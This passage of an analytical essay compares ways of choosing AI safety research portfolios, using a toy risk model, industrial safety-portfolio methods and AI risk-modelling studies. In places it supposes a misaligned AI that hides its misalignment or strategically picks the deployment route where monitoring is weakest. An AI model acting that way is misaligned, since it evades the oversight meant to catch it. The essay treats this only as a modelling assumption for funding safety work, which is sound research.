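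The study's most important limit is that every failure already had a good test. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the agents could do research whose results are hard to judge. In such research, a flawed or dishonest AI researcher could persuade people that it had succeeded when it had not. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Some failures may appear only when an AI system works for days, which would make each experiment slow. They warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Better benchmark scores also do not show that safety research has become three times as productive in Gan's sense, because Gan measures productivity by how much the research lowers the hazard.

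A funder therefore has more reason to wait for AI researchers when success is easy to measure. Improvements in monitoring are fairly easy to measure, because researchers can stage harmful acts and count how many the monitor misses. Suppose that on the shorter timeline AI researchers would deliver the same improvement in monitoring by month 15 without the funder's help. The human project would then matter only from month 6 to month 15, and its value would fall from 0.0426 to 0.0045. If AI researchers could not develop the training method, because nobody could tell whether it had removed misalignment or only hidden it, the training project would keep its value of 0.0352 and become the better choice. Better tests for hidden misalignment would also be worth funding early, since AI researchers would need them before they could take over work on the training method.

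## Choosing a research portfolio by recalculating risk

A project's value depends partly on what others would achieve without it, and partly on what else the same funder supports. A ranking of single projects cannot show the second effect. The main alternative is to compare whole sets of projects, or portfolios:

1. Describe each research direction by its cost, its chance of success and every probability in the risk model that it would change, including any that it would make worse.
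2. List the sets of directions that the budget could cover.
3. For each set, recalculate total risk for every combination of successes and failures, and average the results.
4. Choose the set with the lowest average risk.

This calculation does not use FV or RAW. It can also include a safeguard that does not exist yet, because the analyst can add one to the model for the cases where the research succeeds.

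### Portfolios of safety measures in industry

In *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems*, Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017) developed a version of this method for industrial plants as an alternative to choosing safety measures by importance. They tried both approaches on the airlock of a CANDU nuclear reactor and reported that theirs led to "considerably lower residual risk" at different levels of spending.

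The usual procedure works in rounds. Engineers find the component whose failure matters most to total risk, choose a measure that makes it more reliable, recalculate, and repeat until the money runs out or the risk is acceptable. In a talk on the airlock, *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization*, Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017) followed this procedure using risk reduction worth, which always gives the same order as FV. A valve came first, but engineers could improve it in several ways:

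| Measure for the valve | Annual cost | Remaining share of the valve's failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration test | 30 | 1/10 |
| Sensor | 40 | 1/100 |
| Both together | 60 | 1/10,000 |

Importance does not show which of these to buy. If the test and the sensor worked independently, using both would leave 1/1,000 of the failure probability, but the combination does ten times better than that. It is also cheaper than buying them separately. In the second round, the tank ranked first, but the only measure for it was very expensive, and several cheap measures elsewhere might have reduced risk more. In the third round, the valve and the doors tied.

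Choosing measures in rounds can miss the best combination even when engineers know exactly what each measure would do. Suppose a developer in the four-event model can afford two of three measures, which cost the same and are certain to work. Better training would cut misalignment (M) from 0.2 to 0.08, better monitoring would cut the monitoring miss rate (D) from 0.1 to 0.02, and strict access controls would cut harm in internal use (E) from 0.02 to 0.001. Training is the best single measure, reducing the risk to 0.0055. Monitoring is the best addition, reducing it further to 0.0024. But monitoring and access controls together would reduce the risk to 0.0022, because each greatly reduces the risk from one of the two routes to harm. A developer who had already paid for training could not afford both.

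*Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios* (Mancuso, Compare and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to accidents that unfold over time. Its example is a 2006 fire at an Illinois factory, where vapour from an overheated tank ignited and killed one person. The 18 possible measures can be combined in 262,144 ways, and an ordinary laptop found the best combinations in about a minute. The calculation may become slow with more than about 40 measures, but an analyst can then divide the system into parts.

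With a budget of €600,000 and illustrative costs, three portfolios remained. No other affordable portfolio could lower risk at one stage of the accident without raising it at another. The three differed only in their measures for two of the seven components, one valve and the alarm. Mancuso and colleagues summarise such results with a "core index", the share of the remaining portfolios that include a given measure. A measure with an index of 1 is a safe choice and one with an index of 0 can be dropped, so only the measures in between need more study.

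In a later conference talk, *Risk-based Selection of Mitigation Strategies for Cybersecurity of Electric Power Systems*, Mancuso, Żebrowski and Couce Vieira (2019) applied the portfolio optimisation method to cyber threats against power grids rather than accidental failures.

In the factory example, the effect of each measure on failure probabilities is an input. The 2019 paper acknowledges that specifying all the measures in advance, with their costs and effects, can be difficult in practice. This is harder for a research funder, who also has to estimate whether each project will succeed.

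### Three research directions and money for two

Suppose a funder can afford two of three research directions, each at the same cost. If a direction fails, it changes nothing.

| Direction | Change if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected reduction in risk alone | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | A from 0.5 to 0.1 | 60% | 0.0047 | 0.71 | 1.7 |
| Monitoring | D from 0.1 to 0.02 | 60% | 0.0047 | 0.71 | 7.4 |
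| Internal-use safeguards | E from 0.02 to 0.005 | 90% | 0.0026 | 0.28 | 14.5 |

FV favours audits and monitoring. So does a list of the directions' expected benefits, even though every figure in that list is correct.

To value audits and internal-use safeguards as a pair, the analyst weights the risk reduction from each outcome by its probability. The chance that both succeed is 54%, which would reduce risk by 0.01081. The chance that only the audits succeed is 6%, for a reduction of 0.00784, and the chance that only the internal-use safeguards succeed is 36%, for a reduction of 0.00285. With the remaining 4% chance that both fail, the expected reduction is 0.00733. Monitoring and internal-use safeguards together have the same expected reduction, but audits and monitoring together have only 0.00715 because they protect the same route.

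When projects succeed or fail independently and each affects a different event, the analyst can replace each event's probability with its average after the research, such as 0.26 for A, and calculate the model only once.

Ranking by RAW selects monitoring and internal-use safeguards, one of the two best pairs, but only by luck, because E's high RAW does not depend on what the research would achieve. If the internal-use project could lower E only from 0.02 to 0.019, the ranking would still select the same pair. That pair would then be worth 0.0049, about a third less than audits and monitoring.

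The better pairs are ahead by less than 3% in this example. The gap grows if the research is more reliable. If all three directions were certain to succeed, a pair that includes internal-use safeguards would give a 15% larger reduction than audits and monitoring. The gap also grows if audits and monitoring depend on the same scientific advance, such as a better way to detect deception. If the two always succeed or fail together, funding both gives a reduction of only 0.0056, while the other pairs still give 0.0073. This dependence would not change a ranking of single projects, since each project's own chance of success is still 60%.

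A funder who can wait for the first result before choosing the second project does better than with any fixed pair. The best plan starts with audits. If they succeed, the deployment route is already fairly safe and the remaining money should go to internal use. If they fail, the remaining money should go to monitoring. The plan's expected reduction is 0.0082, 12% more than that of the best fixed pair, although waiting could cancel the gain if AI systems are advancing quickly. Mancuso and colleagues suggest a similar extension as future work, in which operators would activate safety measures according to the plant's state.

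### What current AI risk models can supply

The four-event model is a toy, so a funder would need a serious risk model before using this method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, is one of the most developed proposals. It estimates harm in a given scenario from four quantities: how many people or groups attempt an attack, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success causes. It breaks the probability of success down into the steps an attacker has to complete.

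They developed the method on cyber attacks. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possible scenarios, which they narrowed to a representative few. For each, they first use past attacks and expert advice to estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how the figures would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and revise them. Finally, a simulation draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

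Murray and colleagues suggest using such models to find "bottlenecks", the steps that do most to hold attackers back, and to direct defensive resources accordingly. In a simple chain of steps, the least likely step is also the one with the highest RAW, as in Carlsmith's argument, so finding it does not show where a defender could achieve most. Comparing the chain with and without AI is more informative. Take an invented attack with three steps:

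| Step | Probability without AI | Probability with AI | RAW without AI | RAW with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain access | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Write the malware | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Avoid detection | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Whole attack | 0.02 | 0.12 | | |

AI makes the attack six times more likely to succeed, mostly by making the malware easier to write. A safeguard that made the malware as hard to write as it was before AI would cut the attack's probability of success from 0.12 to 0.03. The comparison therefore identifies a promising research target, even though the RAW of the malware-writing step has fallen from 10 to 2.5. It does not show whether anyone knows how to build the safeguard.

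According to Jackson and colleagues, who reviewed the companion study of cyber attacks, AI increased risk across the types of attack, but for different reasons. Sometimes it gave attackers new abilities, and sometimes it let them work faster or brought in less skilled attackers. A funder would need to know which reason applies, because a project that makes malware harder to write may do little to stop an attacker who tries more often.

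To choose a portfolio with this method, the funder would also have to ask the experts how likely each step would be if a given research direction succeeded. The method's structure suits this use, since the funder could run the simulation once for each set of projects. The loss-of-control scenarios that concern many alignment researchers would be harder to assess. Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover them but have tested it extensively only on cyber attacks, and there are no past cases of loss of control without AI to use as a baseline.

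Their model also leaves out some links between its parts, such as the one between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although they acknowledge that more people might try if attacks worked more often. Suppose a safeguard halves the chance of success and this discourages a fifth of attempts. Expected damage then falls by 60%, but the model would predict a fall of 50%.

### Dependence and disagreement between models

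Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They found that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which they consider rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. The number of possible links between pairs of parameters rises from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten, and each link needs its own estimate.

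Most models are also static. They describe one likely attack against fixed defences, but attackers and defenders both adapt. Analysts could build these responses into a model, but that would require additional uncertain estimates. They could instead keep the model simple and replace it often, although participants worried that the field has too few people and too little money to do so.

Nobody can check a model of catastrophe against past catastrophes, so workshop participants looked for partial tests. One is whether the importance ranking of a model's variables stays stable when different experts supply the inputs. Jackson and colleagues propose measuring this with Shapley values, which divide a joint result among its contributors by giving each the average of what it adds over every order in which they could join.

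Checking for a stable order is a reasonable test of whether a model is coherent, but a stable order can still lead to the wrong portfolio. The funder in the worked example cannot afford all three directions, which together would reduce risk by 0.0098. The Shapley values are 0.0036 each for audits and monitoring and 0.0026 for internal-use safeguards. They add up to the correct total, unlike FVs, and they allow for overlap. But a funder who chose the two highest values would again pick the wrong pair, audits and monitoring, because a Shapley value averages over all possible sets of directions and the funder can buy only one set.

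A second test is whether different models give similar results. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models, and argue that whether they rank interventions in the same order may matter more for a decision than whether they estimate the same amount of risk. When the results differ, the difference shows which assumptions matter most.

The four-event model gives an example in both its original version and its strategic version, in which a misaligned system picks the route more likely to succeed.

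| Plan | Reduction in the original version | Reduction in the strategic version |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and monitoring | 0.00715 | 0.00504 |
| Audits and internal-use safeguards | 0.00733 | 0.00468 |
| Audits first, then choose | 0.00819 | 0.00612 |

The order of the two fixed pairs reverses if the system is strategic. Such a system keeps using deployment until at least one safeguard there improves, and funding both audits and monitoring raises the chance of that from 60% to 84%. Audits and monitoring are therefore the better pair if the strategic version has more than about a one in three chance of being right. But both versions favour the same staged plan, with the same second choice after each result, so a funder who can wait does not have to settle which version is correct.

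Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they all leave out the same scenarios. Workshop participants noted that many methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some scenarios. Jackson and colleagues think lower bounds may be enough for prioritizing safeguards. That is true if the same safeguards would reduce risk in both the missing scenarios and the modeled ones. If every model left out internal use, all of them would show no benefit from internal-use safeguards.

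### What the extra judgments cost

The judgments needed to recalculate risk are usually much harder to obtain than the computing power. A funder choosing four of ten directions has only 210 sets to compare. But even with only four events, the funder has to estimate each direction's chance of success and its effect on each event. That makes 10 chances and 40 effects, though many of the effects will be zero. Successes might also be related within any of the 45 pairs of directions. FV and RAW use only the four probabilities already in the model.

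Experts' time is scarce too. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the danger in question. They also tried using language models as simulated experts, and the models' estimates closely followed the trends and reasoning of one of two human groups. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is partly circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system the analyst is trying to assess.

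A funder could more cheaply survey a large group of researchers, asking them to score each direction for importance and for how likely work on it is to succeed. This would improve on FV by including opinions about what research can achieve, but the average scores would still rate each direction separately. If audits and monitoring both scored well, the results would not show their overlap. It would help to also ask how much one direction would be worth if another had already succeeded, at least for the pairs that seem most likely to interact.

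The results can also look more exact than they are. Nobody could estimate the inputs well enough to distinguish 0.00733 from 0.00715, so a funder should treat those two portfolios as tied. Jackson and colleagues report similar doubts about detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Toppila and Salo's *Selection of risk reduction portfolios under interval-valued probabilities* notes that the best portfolio can be sensitive to uncertainty about failure probabilities, so its method uses a range for each probability instead of a single figure.

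In the original version of the model, if the projects succeed or fail independently, internal-use safeguards belong in the best pair whenever their chance of success is at least about 84%, whatever the chances of the other two directions. The other place should go to whichever of audits and monitoring is more likely to succeed. The funder therefore needs only a rough estimate for safeguards and a comparison between audits and monitoring, rather than three exact probabilities.

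An applicant also has the most to gain from exaggerating in that comparison. Audits and monitoring are tied at 60%, so a monitoring team that claimed 65% would win the second place. Applicants have less influence over FV and RAW because they do not supply the numbers, although whoever builds the risk model can change both by dividing events differently. Independent experts should therefore estimate the chances of success, and the funder can test how carefully those experts check the figures they receive. Murray and colleagues did something similar when they falsified three of twelve estimates before sending the set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three false ones. One expert is very little evidence, but the test is easy to repeat.

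Simple screening is better when the only question is which proposals deserve a closer look. In the original version, research that addresses only internal use can remove at most 0.0038 of risk (FV multiplied by total risk). If the same money would remove 0.005 elsewhere, a funder can reject such a project without estimating its chance of success. Funders should screen directions that need each other, such as an interpretability tool and the procedures for using it, as one candidate, because screening them separately may discard both.

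Screening may also be enough when the budget covers nearly every good proposal, or when the grants are small. In the worked example, choosing the best fixed pair instead of the FV pair gained less than 3%. If the analysis took a larger share of the budget than that, the funder would probably do better to spend the money on research. The possible gain is much greater for larger programmes whose projects protect the same route or rely on the same advance. Recalculating risk for the few portfolios that pass the screen also requires far fewer judgments than fully modelling every proposal.
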